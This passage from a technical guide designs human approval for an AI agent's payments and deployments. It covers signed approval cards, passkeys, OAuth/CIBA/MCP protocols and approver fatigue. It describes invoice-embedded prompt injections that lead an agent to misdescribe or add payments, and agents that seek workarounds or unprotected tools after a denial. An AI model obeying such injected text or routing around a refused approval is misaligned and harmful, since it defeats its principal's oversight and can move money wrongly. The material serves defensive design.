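They can't freeze the live server, though. The UT Austin slides deal with changing conditions by recording what the person reviewed and checking it again at the last moment. In their course quiz example, the program confirms that the file's hash, the code branch and the recipients haven't changed, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is still unpublished. For Dana, the equivalent condition might be that version 2.7 is still live. If an engineer has installed something else since she approved, the script could have a different effect. The slides warn developers to "never silently stretch the old approval", so the program should prepare a new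 request.

The payment and the deployment should each have their own record and signature, as with the emailed codes. A standing grant would need its own signed limits.

### What the approval card shows

An approval card is the description of a pending action on which the approver decides. The card for the payment could look like this:

```
PAY 4,800.00 USD

Account       4417123456, bank 012345678
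Payee name    Supplier Ltd (as given in the order)
Reference     INV-2041
Warning       First payment to this account
Ordered by    Email from dana@example.com, 09:12
              Contains text from other people
Answer by     09:27
```

The program takes the amount, account, payee name and reference from the saved record. It adds the warning from its own payment history and the email details from the record it made when the message arrived. None of this comes from the agent's description of the proposed action.

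A card written by the agent can misrepresent the call, though it would be easier to produce and might be more pleasant to read. The agent could write "Pay the Supplier Ltd invoice Dana forwarded this morning, 4,800 USD", which fits a payment to a thief's account as well as one to the supplier's. The agent may describe the payment falsely because it followed a hidden instruction in the invoice, or wrongly because it misread the invoice. In both cases Dana would approve the description, and the program would run the call. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers and found that refusals of harmful requests rose from 30% to 98% when the card came from the call itself. The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

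If Dana also wants the agent's explanation, the program can show it in a separate box below the facts, with a label saying that the agent wrote it and it may be false.

The card has to show every value that could make the action harmful. For the payment, that means the whole account number, because an attacker may be able to find an account with the same last four digits. For an email, it means every recipient, including anyone blind-copied. Someone outside the company may have chosen some of these values, so the program should treat them as plain text and make invisible characters visible. Otherwise, a payee name padded with blank characters could push the account number off the screen.

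A deployment is harder to describe, and few people could judge one from a 64-character hash. The card could show the server, the old and new versions, the lines of the script changed since the last approved run, and a short report from a sandboxed trial. The hash stays in the record, where software can compare it.

The record can also include a hash of the approval card. Bernstein, an open-source project that sends approval cards to chat services, hashes the card's fields and requires the approver's decision to include the same hash. If an action is irreversible, the warning is one of those fields, so nobody can remove it without changing the hash. This ties the decision to a particular version of the card, but it doesn't prove that Dana's screen displayed that version.

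### What the passkey doesn't show

A passkey signs the challenge without displaying it. When Dana puts her finger on the sensor, her phone may show the names of the website and her account, but it can't show the payee or the amount, because the challenge is only a string of bits. She sees those details on the approval page.

Anyone who controls that page can therefore show her the card for a 200 USD payment while her passkey signs the challenge for a different payment. The signature would be valid, and the program would execute the payment that the device signed. A passkey's phishing protection doesn't help, since it only stops pages at other addresses.

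So the page has to come from the machine that holds the saved records, where the agent has no shell and can't edit files. It shouldn't load scripts from advertising or analytics companies, because those scripts could change what Dana sees. It also mustn't run code hidden in a payee name or an email subject.

Her phone could also be compromised. For payment apps on phones, the EU regulation requires separate secure execution environments and mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device. A web page can provide much less of this protection than a dedicated app.

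A hardware device with its own screen avoids the need to trust the page, and works like this:

1. The computer sends the device the whole payment record, not just the hash.
2. The device displays the account and the amount from that record.
3. Dana compares them with the supplier's contract or another independent source, and presses a button.
4. The device calculates the hash itself and signs it.

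A tampered page could send the device a false record, but the false account number would then appear on the device's screen. The device can show the number only if it can parse the record. If it receives only a hash, that is all it can display, and Dana is no better off than with a passkey. The display also doesn't help if she compares its number with the one on the tampered page.

Dana may not need to build any of this for payments. Some banks let one user prepare a payment and another release it in the bank's own app. If she gives the agent only the right to prepare payments, she can check the payee and amount in that app, and the bank ties her approval to those details. She would still need her own approval program for the deployment script.

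### Microsoft's action-bound approval design

Microsoft has put a similar procedure into its Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling what agents do. The developers record their main design choices in short documents, and Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* explains that a choice marked "accepted" has been implemented. The approval design is ADR 0030, dated June 2026.

As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the toolkit writes the whole action in a canonical form based on RFC 8785 and ties the approval to the hash of that form. It uses up the approval when the action runs and refuses the action if any check fails. When the researchers changed an action after approval, the toolkit detected the mismatch and didn't run it. Each log entry also contains a hash of earlier entries, so later tampering leaves traces. A language model can give advice, but its output can't count as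 a human's approval.

The researchers found one departure from RFC 8785, which the project documents. The toolkit writes decimal numbers as Python does, so 4800.0 keeps its ".0", while RFC 8785 requires 4800. Three of the five numbers they tried would have hashed differently in a program written in another language. Such a program would refuse a genuine approval rather than accept a false one. Writing amounts in whole cents avoids the problem.

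ADR 0030 doesn't require the approver to sign the action. It also lets whoever builds the surrounding software decide where approval happens and what the card shows. Dana's developer could use the toolkit to bind the approval to the action, and add the passkey and approval page separately.

The toolkit also has a simpler approval workflow that a developer could easily mistake for the same thing. Microsoft's tutorial *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows* shows how to pause an agent and send a request to an outside service such as Slack. The toolkit sensibly denies the action if nobody has set up an approver, if the approver doesn't answer in time (five minutes by default), or if an error occurs. But the example request contains only the rule, the policy, the agent, the word "transfer", the list of approvers and the time, with no amount, payee or hash. The reply consists of "approved": true,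 an approver's email address and a reason.

For Dana's invoice, that request would look the same whether the agent was about to send 4,800 USD to the supplier or 48,000 USD to someone else. The tutorial's later example shows that an approval function can read the amount, so the developer could add it to the message, along with the account number and the hash. The program should then accept a reply only if it contains the same hash and a valid signature from Dana's passkey. The signature is needed because anyone who can answer the request can type her email address into the approver field.

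## Protocols that carry a request for approval

Dana controls the program that asks for her approval, but another company runs the payment service. If that company wants its own proof that she approved, the two systems need a common format for the request and the answer. Several published protocols define one, and they differ most in how precisely the approval describes the payment.

### Access tokens

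Most of these protocols build on OAuth, the usual way to give a program limited access to a person's account. Dana logs in at an authorization server, which asks her what the program may do. The server issues an access token, a string that the program attaches to each request. A token usually lists scopes, broad permissions such as "payments:send". The payment service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the request. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. Many programs also get a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens without involving Dana, so an agent can keep working for days after a single login.

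### RFC 9470: asking for a stronger or fresher login

Suppose the agent's token allows payments, but Dana logged in eight hours ago with only a password. The payment service wants better proof for 4,800 USD. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define how the service can ask for it. This is RFC 9470. The service refuses the payment and returns:

```
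HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
    error_description="Please log in again for this payment",
    acr_values="passkey", max_age="60"
```

- **error** tells the agent's software that the login behind the token isn't good enough.
- **acr_values** lists the acceptable kinds of authentication, in order of preference. A name such as "passkey" means whatever the service and the authorization server have agreed, since the standard doesn't rank methods.
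- **max_age** is the number of seconds that may have passed since Dana last actively logged in.

The rest of the exchange goes like this:

1. The software sends Dana's browser to the authorization server, along with the two requirements.
2. Dana logs in with her passkey.
3. The server issues a new token that records the method (acr) and the time of the login (auth_time).
4. The software repeats the payment request with the new token.
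5. The payment service checks both values and makes the payment.

Refreshing a token doesn't change its auth_time, so the agent can't make an old login look recent. If Dana can't meet the requirement, the server should return an error rather than a weaker token. Otherwise the software could keep fetching tokens that the payment service rejects.

The challenge contains no payee or amount, so the new token proves only that Dana logged in recently. An agent under an attacker's control could wait for her to log in for the supplier's invoice and use the token to pay someone else. A 60-second limit shortens that opportunity but doesn't remove it. The limit can't be much shorter, because the token has to reach the payment service before the time runs out.

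The procedure also requires Dana to be at a browser, but an email can start an agent run when she isn't, for example while she is on a train.

### CIBA: contacting the person on another device

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) doesn't need a browser on the agent's side. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank teller who needs a customer at the branch to authenticate. The teller's system asks the authorization server to contact the customer, often on a smartphone.

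For Dana's payment, the approval program would send these fields to the authorization server, after proving its own identity:

```
scope=openid payments:send
login_hint=dana@example.com
acr_values=passkey
binding_message=R118-K7Q4
requested_expiry=900
```

The login hint identifies the person to contact. The program should take it from the identity map, because an agent that could choose the hint could send the question to an accomplice. The server replies immediately, before Dana has seen anything:

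```
{"auth_req_id":"<random identifier>",
 "expires_in":900, "interval":5}
```

It then contacts Dana, authenticates her and asks for her decision. The program can get the result in three ways, and it has to choose one when it registers with the server:

- **Poll.** The program asks the server for the result at intervals, here no more than once every five seconds.
- **Ping.** The server notifies the program that the result is ready, and the program collects it.
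- **Push.** The server delivers the tokens directly. The program has to check a signed statement containing hashes of the tokens, in case someone else sent them.

Polling is probably the simplest method for a small company, because the approval program doesn't need an address that outsiders can reach. Apereo's *OpenID Connect* documentation for its CAS login server describes all three methods, while Ubisecure's *OpenID Connect CIBA authentication method Developer Guide* lists only polling.

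The **binding message** is a short text that helps Dana match the prompt on her phone to the request that caused it. Fernandez and colleagues suggest a random code that appears on both devices. A bank customer can compare the code on the phone with the one on the teller's screen, but Dana sent her request by email and may have no second screen to compare it with.

Some systems therefore use the field for a description. Auth0's sample code for agents builds the message from the tool call's arguments. A profile from ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires a readable statement of purpose. Dana's program could write "Pay 4800 USD to Supplier Ltd, account 4417123456".

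That would help her, but the binding message must be fairly short, and the server may reject text it can't display. The client writes the message, so an agent that controls the client could describe one payment and make another. Even an accurate message doesn't limit what the token allows. In Auth0's sample, the user sees a question about a particular call, but the scope is "example:trade", which doesn't identify a specific trade.

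CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the person must supply before the server sends a prompt. It stops strangers who know only Dana's address from sending prompts to her phone. But the client is not allowed to store the code, so Dana would have to include it in every emailed order, and a thief could find it in her sent messages.

### Rich Authorization Requests: naming the transaction

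Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, fill the gap left by scopes. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a field called authorization_details, which describes the requested permission in structured form. For Dana's invoice it might contain:

```
[{"type":"payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount":{"currency":"USD","amount":"4800.00"},
  "creditorName":"Supplier Ltd",
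  "creditorAccount":{"bank_code":"012345678",
                     "account":"4417123456"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured":"INV-2041"}]
```

The "type" field determines which other fields the object may contain. The authorization server must reject unknown types, unknown fields and missing required fields. The server then asks Dana to consent to the details and attaches the approved version to the token. The payment service compares the token with the payment it is about to make, and should refuse to make it if the account numbers differ.

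A client can use this field almost anywhere it could use a scope, including in a CIBA request. The server can then contact Dana on her phone, show her the actual payee and amount, and issue a token for that payment. This comes much closer to the dynamic linking that EU law requires of banks. Dana still has to trust the authorization server to display the details correctly.

A few choices could undo the benefit:

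- **A broad scope in the same request.** If the request also contains "payments:send", the token may allow other payments too. The standard recommends that a service use either scopes or detailed requests, not both.
- **Details that pass through a browser.** Someone could change them on the way, so the client should sign the request or send it directly to the authorization server.
- **A token that works twice.** The standard's sample token for a payment lasts an hour, so the payment service also has to enforce single use.

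The client also has to know which fields a service expects. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026), an individual draft by Zehavi of Raiffeisen Bank International, would let a service answer an incomplete request with an error and the details it needs, which the client could copy into its next request. The draft is not yet a standard, so developers usually have to get the fields from the service's documentation.

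### Approval in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Each tool sits behind an MCP server, and the agent's software acts as the client. The current rules on permissions, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), include a "step-up authorization flow". This flow adds permissions and, unlike step-up authentication, doesn't require better proof of identity.

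Suppose the agent's token lets it prepare payments but not send them. When it calls the payment tool, the server replies:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="payments:send"
```

The client adds the missing scope to the ones it has already requested and sends Dana to the authorization server to consent. It then retries the call with the new token, at most a few times. The server should ask for everything the call needs in one reply, so Dana doesn't have to consent repeatedly.

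This is a poor way to approve one payment because it amounts to standing permission for the whole category. The flow also applies only to servers the client reaches over HTTP, and even there authorization is optional. A payment tool that runs as a local program on the agent's machine gets its credentials from its environment and may never prompt the user for approval.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a separate feature called elicitation, which lets a server request input from the user during a tool call. In form mode, the client collects the answers. This is convenient for choosing a delivery date, but an approval collected this way isn't independent of the agent, because it passes through the agent's software.

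URL mode, which Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in its November version, sends the user to a web page instead. The server supplies a message and a link, which the client shows to Dana, and she completes the interaction on the page. According to WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, the server tracks completion itself and the client never receives the sensitive data. The client's token also stays the same, as the Model Context Protocol proposal for this mode explains, so Dana's approval gives the agent no lasting new permission.

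The server has to verify the identity of whoever opens the link. Suppose Bob starts a request to connect a payment account and forwards the link to Dana. If she logs in and accepts, a server that skips this check might connect her account to his agent. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) quotes the specification's rule requiring the check. The server can compare the user in the browser with the user on whose behalf the agent connected.

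### Why WorkOS chose a browser approval

WorkOS's tutorial *Step-up authentication for AI agents* (August 2026) gives two reasons for not building on RFC 9470 yet, although the standard looks like a good fit for an MCP server that requires a fresh login. Very few MCP clients can handle the RFC 9470 challenge mid-session. A client that doesn't support it passes the model a generic error, and the model may respond with an apology and try something else. In WorkOS's own product, the login endpoint that MCP clients use also had no documented support for max_age.

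The company's alternative uses an ordinary tool call and a web page:

1. The agent calls a sensitive tool. The server saves the call as a pending approval and returns a link, with an instruction not to retry automatically.
2. The user opens the link and logs in again if the last login is too old for that action.
3. The page shows the action and its arguments, and the user approves or refuses. The server checks the age of the login again at this point, in case the page has been open since before lunch.
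4. The agent repeats the call with the approval's identifier.
5. The server checks the user, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the status and the expiry time. If all of them match, it marks the approval as used and runs the tool.

The protocol part of this explanation is still correct. The MCP text of 28 July 2026 doesn't list RFC 9470 among its standards, and WorkOS confirmed in September that the error code and the max_age field are absent. The claim about clients is harder to check, because WorkOS doesn't say which ones it tried. It is consistent with a February forum post, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), in which a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that even the simpler request for another scope required logging out completely. One report about one version doesn't show how clients behave in October, so a developer should test the client they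 plan to use.

WorkOS's sample code would also need a change to handle Dana's payment. It calculates the hash using a list of the top-level argument names, so JavaScript leaves out any nested field whose name isn't on that list. This does no harm in the tutorial, where the only argument is the name of an environment to delete. But if the account number were inside a "creditorAccount" object, as in the example above, someone could change it without changing the hash. Dana wouldn't see the number either, because the approval page would show the object as "[object Object]". A developer can fix both problems by hashing the full canonical record and displaying every nested value.

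In the tutorial, the agent passes the link to the user in a chat. For an email agent like Dana's, the approval server should send the link to her phone itself, because an attacker who controlled the agent could withhold the link or replace it with a fake one.

### Agent Payments Protocol: signed mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It deals with purchases by agents and uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a buyer has authorized. The first version had three kinds:

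- A **cart mandate** is for a purchase that the buyer approves on the spot. The merchant signs the list of items and the price, and the buyer then signs to accept them.
- An **intent mandate** is for a purchase that the agent makes later, when the buyer is away. It describes in ordinary language what the buyer wants, and can add limits such as permitted merchants, specific products and an expiry time.
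- A **payment mandate** tells the payment network and the buyer's bank that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present.

A cart mandate fixes the merchant, the goods and the total, because changing any of them would invalidate a signature. It doesn't show that the merchant is honest or that the buyer's screen displayed the right cart.

An intent mandate leaves much more for the agent to decide. If Dana signs "a quiet printer for the office, under 300 USD", the agent still decides which printers count as quiet, and text on a shop's website could influence that choice. Her signature proves that she gave the instruction but not that the purchase fits it, so in practice she has signed a standing grant. She should use the structured limits wherever she can and keep the expiry short.

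AP2 isn't a natural fit for the 4,800 USD invoice because the supplier wants a bank transfer. The protocol's first version focused on card payments and left bank transfers for later.

### The protocols compared

MCP has two rows in this table because its two mechanisms do different things.

| Protocol | Who contacts Dana | What the approval names | What the agent's side receives | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
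| RFC 9470 | The client, through a browser | A kind of login and its maximum age | A new token | Published standard, but few MCP clients handle it, according to WorkOS |
| CIBA | The authorization server | A scope, with a short message | Tokens, by poll, ping or push | Final specification; products include Auth0, Apereo and Ubisecure |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Depends on the protocol that carries them | The exact payment, if the fields include it | A token limited to those details | Published standard, but each service defines its own fields |
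| MCP scope step-up | The client, through a browser | A category of actions | A token with more scopes | In the current specification; client support varies |
| MCP URL mode | The client, with a link from the server | Whatever the server's page shows | The result of the tool call, with no new token | In the specification since November 2025; optional for clients |
| AP2 | The shopping agent or the buyer's payment app | A cart, or a description of what to buy | A signed mandate | Public since September 2025; Google announced more than 60 partner organizations |

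CIBA with Rich Authorization Requests best suits a payment to a new account, if Dana's payment service and authorization server support both. Otherwise, she can use a browser approval like the one from WorkOS and sign the payment record with her passkey.

### Waiting, timing out and resuming

Dana may take ten minutes to answer, and the language model shouldn't keep running during that time. The software can save the order and end the run while the approval program waits for the answer. This matters more since MCP's July revision. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* reports that the protocol's transport no longer keeps state between requests. A server can't use an open session to keep track of a paused call, so the retry has to include an identifier, as it does in WorkOS's design.

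With CIBA polling, the program polls the server at most once every five seconds unless the server sets a different interval. If the server returns "slow_down", the program must add at least five seconds to the interval. At the five-second interval, a request that lasts 15 minutes leads to at most about 180 polling requests, while Dana sees only one prompt.

The deadline has to leave time for Dana to answer and for the agent to act on her approval. WorkOS's approvals expire five minutes after the agent's first call, even if the user has approved. If Dana approves after four minutes and 50 seconds, the agent has ten seconds to repeat the call. Separate time limits for her answer and for the payment avoid this problem.

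A retry is safe after a 401 or 403 challenge, because the service refused the first request and no money moved. A timeout is different, since the service may have made the payment before the connection failed. The program therefore needs a rule for each outcome:

| What happens to request r-118 | What the program should do |
|---|---|
| Dana hasn't answered | Wait, and keep the payment as a draft |
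| Dana refuses | Close the request, and don't let the agent ask again for the same order |
| The deadline passes | Treat it as a refusal, and start a new request only if Dana asks for one |
| Dana approves, but the reply containing the token gets lost | Ask her again, because CIBA lets the program collect a token only once |
| The program sends the payment, but gets no reply | Check with the payment service, or repeat the payment under the same unique key |
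| The service confirms the payment | Record it and close the order |

If the token was lost, the program never sent the payment, so it can safely ask Dana for a new approval. If the payment service's reply was lost, a new approval could make her pay twice. If the program used the new request's number, r-119, as the payment key, the service wouldn't recognize the duplicate. The program should therefore not open another request for this invoice until it knows what happened to the first payment.

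Dana can also cause a duplicate payment herself. She might miss the deadline, pay the invoice by hand at 09:40 and forget that she has already emailed the agent a second time. The second email is a different message, so the replay check lets it through. The program should look for other payments with the same payee and invoice number, including ones made outside the agent if the payment service lists them. If it finds one, the approval card should warn her that she may have already paid INV-2041.

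The tool should return clear instructions at each of these points, because the model's next step depends on them. WorkOS warns that vague errors lead to "creative workarounds", such as trying a similar tool that the developer forgot to protect. A message like "Payment pending, do not retry" reduces the risk, but the approval program must still enforce its limits if the model ignores the message.

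## How approvers fail and what helps them

Dana's approval program can show the right account number, tie her signature to it and block any later change. But the company still loses 4,800 USD if she approves a false request without reading it. Attackers have exploited this weakness in ordinary logins for years.

### Push bombing

Suppose a thief has an employee's password, but the login system also asks for approval on the employee's phone. Each time the thief enters the password, the phone shows a prompt. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes push bombing, in which attackers generate hundreds of prompts in a short time until the person presses accept by accident or to make them stop. Tech.co lists Uber, Cisco and Microsoft among the victims.

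Microsoft's studies found that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try (Weinert, 2022, *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*). At that rate, a thief who had the passwords of 200 employees and sent each of them one prompt would have about an 87% chance of at least one acceptance.

Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* covers 15,000 push attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them, seemingly more out of habit than exhaustion. Most of those who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. The attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. on the US East Coast, when many people were logging in anyway.

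The standard response is number matching, in which the user types a two-digit number from the login screen into the app. The thief can see the number because he started the login, but the employee can't. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023) points out that sending more prompts doesn't help him, because each one has a new number. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

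Weinert reports that number matching, combined with details of the app and the login location, "eliminated" these attacks in studies of live customer environments. He doesn't give the number of users or attacks, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. A thief can still get around number matching by phoning the employee, posing as the IT department and reading out the number.

### What carries over to agents

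An employee who gets a login prompt when she isn't logging in has good reason to distrust it. Dana doesn't have that clue, because her agent sends her genuine requests all day.

Number matching also gives less protection when an agent is acting, because it links the prompt to a task but doesn't check whether the action is right. Having to type in an emailed number keeps Dana from approving with a careless tap. But if a hidden instruction in an invoice makes the agent add a second payment to a task she really ordered, the number still appears where she expects it, and she types it in.

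The timing of the attacks applies here too, because a thief who reads Dana's mailbox knows when she sends orders and can send his own among them.

Agents can also overwhelm users with prompts when no attacker is involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way forward after a user denies a request. One refusal can therefore lead to several new prompts.

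The best measurement of how often people refuse dangerous commands comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands.

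Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the others. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, so this doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. Still, it is a reason not to expect much from a warning email to staff.

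### Earned trust or inattention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

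Anthropic thinks users gradually come to trust the agent and change how they supervise it. New users check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

The interruptions are only weak evidence for Anthropic's interpretation. People who approve every action can object when asked for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. In Anthropic's classification, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Few of the listed reasons have much to do with security. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agent autonomy from the start.

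Both explanations are probably partly true, but even well-earned trust has limited value here. From hundreds of successful tasks, Dana can learn a lot about the agent's ordinary mistakes but almost nothing about what happens when a thief writes to it. Interrupting the agent works for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but it is much less useful after a bank transfer.

### One false request in 33 days

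Suppose Dana's agent sends her 60 approval requests a day and one in 2,000 is false. She then gets a false request about every 33 days (2,000 / 60).

If the approver approves everything without reading, 99.95% of her answers are correct, so reading keeps seeming unnecessary to her. If she reads each prompt properly, at 20 seconds a prompt, she spends about 11 hours reading for every false request she receives. If she performed like the testers who had already seen 50 prompts, she would catch one false request in 20, or about one every 22 months.

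A more suspicious approver also refuses more genuine requests. Suppose she catches 80% of false requests but mistakenly refuses 1% of genuine ones. If one prompt in 2,000 is false, she refuses about 20 genuine requests in every 2,000 prompts. Only about one refusal in 26 is then justified, so she would soon start to doubt her suspicions.

Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Anthropic's experiment is closer to Dana's situation, but each tester saw one dangerous command in a single session, so dangerous commands were far more frequent than one in 2,000.

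This affects the earlier calculation of when asking is worth the trouble, which assumed that Dana catches a fixed share of false orders. In practice, each unnecessary prompt makes her slightly less likely to catch one.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Running commands in a sandbox removes many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code. For Dana, that would mean about 10 prompts a day instead of 60. If the false request is still among them, she would see it just as often, but it would now be one prompt in 320. However, a badly configured sandbox lets harmful commands through without a prompt.

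The software can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people do seem to read plans. A plan doesn't specify an account number, though, so a payment still needs its own approval.

Prompts also need to be intelligible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command and not its effect on the files. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

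### Queues, limits and timeouts

A few simple rules keep false requests from piling up on Dana's phone:

- **One pending request at a time.** Dana can't confuse two requests if she sees only one, and nobody can bury a false one in a stack. The drawback is that an unanswered request holds up everything behind it.
- **A rate limit.** The program might send at most five requests an hour. After two refusals, it could stop accepting orders from that channel until Dana has looked into them. An attacker can exploit the limit to block her genuine orders for a while, but that is better than a false payment.
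- **Refusal on timeout.** The approval program already treats a missed deadline as a refusal, which costs Dana an occasional genuine request. In the Cisco Talos data, login requests lapsed after 60 seconds, and "no response" was the most common reason for an attack to fail.

Rate limits mainly defend against barrages. They would have stopped few of the successful attacks in Cisco's data, because most victims gave in within five requests.

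### A second approver or a delay

Dana could also require the bookkeeper's approval for large payments. If each of them independently misses 20% of false requests, both miss only 4%. If each misses 86%, as the testers did, both still miss about 75%. The gain is even smaller if Dana assumes that the bookkeeper has checked the account number and the bookkeeper assumes that Dana has. Each should review the request without seeing the other's answer, and preferably they should check different things. The bookkeeper could compare the account with the contract while Dana confirms that she ordered the work. Requiring both approvals takes up a second person's time and delays payments when either of them is away.

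A delay gives Dana a chance to recheck her own decision. After she approves a payment to a new account, the program could hold it until the next morning and send a notice to her phone. She may read the account number more carefully then than she did between two meetings. Cancelling should be very easy, because a mistaken cancellation does little harm. The notice mustn't go only to her mailbox, where a thief could delete it.

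A delay slows the payment, but most suppliers won't notice. It is a poor fit for the deployment script if the script fixes an urgent fault, and it is no use once an action has happened. It also fails if Dana ignores the notice as readily as the prompt, so she should get notices only for the few actions that justify them.

### Standing grants

A standing grant removes prompts for a repeated action. Suppose Dana's hosting company charges up to 600 USD a month, which is over her limit for payments without confirmation. She could sign this once with her passkey:

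```
{"account":"2209876543","expires":"2027-01-05",
"max_each_cents":60000,"max_payments":3,
"payee":"Hosting Ltd","purpose":"standing-grant",
"tool":"send_payment"}
```

The grant fixes the payee and account and limits the amount, the number of payments and the time. Anyone who misuses it can trigger at most three payments of 600 USD, or 1,800 USD in total, and the money can go only to the hosting company. If the grant didn't fix the account number, a thief could have the same sum paid into his own account.

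People tend to write much broader grants when the software makes it easy. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had by June 2026 switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Dana's approval card shouldn't have a "don't ask again" button. She should create grants in the control panel, where she isn't trying to get rid of a prompt.

Yan tested standing rules on 113 people from outside the software industry in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Everyone supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action, another decided only when a model referred an action to them, and a third began by setting a rule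 of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they hadn't simply allowed too much in advance, but they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them, though Yan didn't test that explanation. The comparison is also limited because some of this group joined later without random assignment and no real money was at stake.

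Yan's rules covered whole categories, such as spending money, so the result provides little evidence about a grant limited to one payee and one account. But it suggests that an "ask" rule alone gives weak protection. Seven in 18 actions were out of bounds, so rarity can't explain the failures. People approved many of these because the actions seemed helpful.

### Genuine consent pages

Checking an approval page's address, as careful users do, doesn't protect them from attacks that use the real page. Microsoft's *Defending against evolving identity attack techniques* (2025) describes consent phishing, in which an attacker emails the victim a link for granting permissions to a malicious app.

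A related trick uses the short codes that connect a new device to an account. The Hacker News' *The New Phishing Click* (2026) reports that a criminal service called EvilTokens compromised more than 340 organizations within five weeks. Victims received a code, entered it on Microsoft's genuine page and completed their usual second factor. This gave the attacker a refresh token that opened their mailbox, files, calendar and contacts and kept working after a password reset. Entering a code connects a session to an account but doesn't show who started the session. Here the attacker had started it and sent the code, so victims gave him access to their own accounts.

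In November 2026, researchers at the email security company Proofpoint described a version aimed at AI agents, which they call BluePhishing. It concerns Entra, Microsoft's identity system, where an agent blueprint is a template that defines an agent's configuration, credentials and permissions. IlSoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio* explains the steps:

1. The attacker creates a malicious blueprint in his own organization's account.
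2. He sends an employee or administrator at the target company a consent link.
3. The victim accepts, and Entra registers the blueprint at the victim's company with permission to create agent identities there.
4. The attacker uses the blueprint's credentials to create identities, up to 250 from one blueprint. They can inherit the permissions configured in it.
5. He obtains access tokens for them and reaches the company's data.

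The victim never gives away a password. Some of the inherited permissions don't appear in Entra's administration portal, so an administrator may not find them there. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) had warned in June that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach every agent identity based on it, in any organization.

IlSoftware.it describes the BluePhishing research as a proof of concept, not an observed campaign, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, suggests that criminals are already using the technique. Proofpoint did observe an earlier campaign, which had modest results. SC Media reports that more than two dozen users authorized the attackers' apps in early 2025, and that account takeovers followed in five cases.

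None of the protections on Dana's payment approvals would help here, because the consent page belongs to Microsoft and her passkey works normally on it. She has to treat consent to a new app or agent like an addition to the identity map, starting from the control panel and never from a link in a message. SC Media's *OAuth token abuse* recommends limiting users' consent to low-impact permissions for verified publishers, or requiring an administrator's approval for every app. Like any second approver, an administrator may start approving requests out of habit. If someone consents by mistake, the company has to remove the app and its permissions, because changing the password isn't enough.

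### Models as approvers

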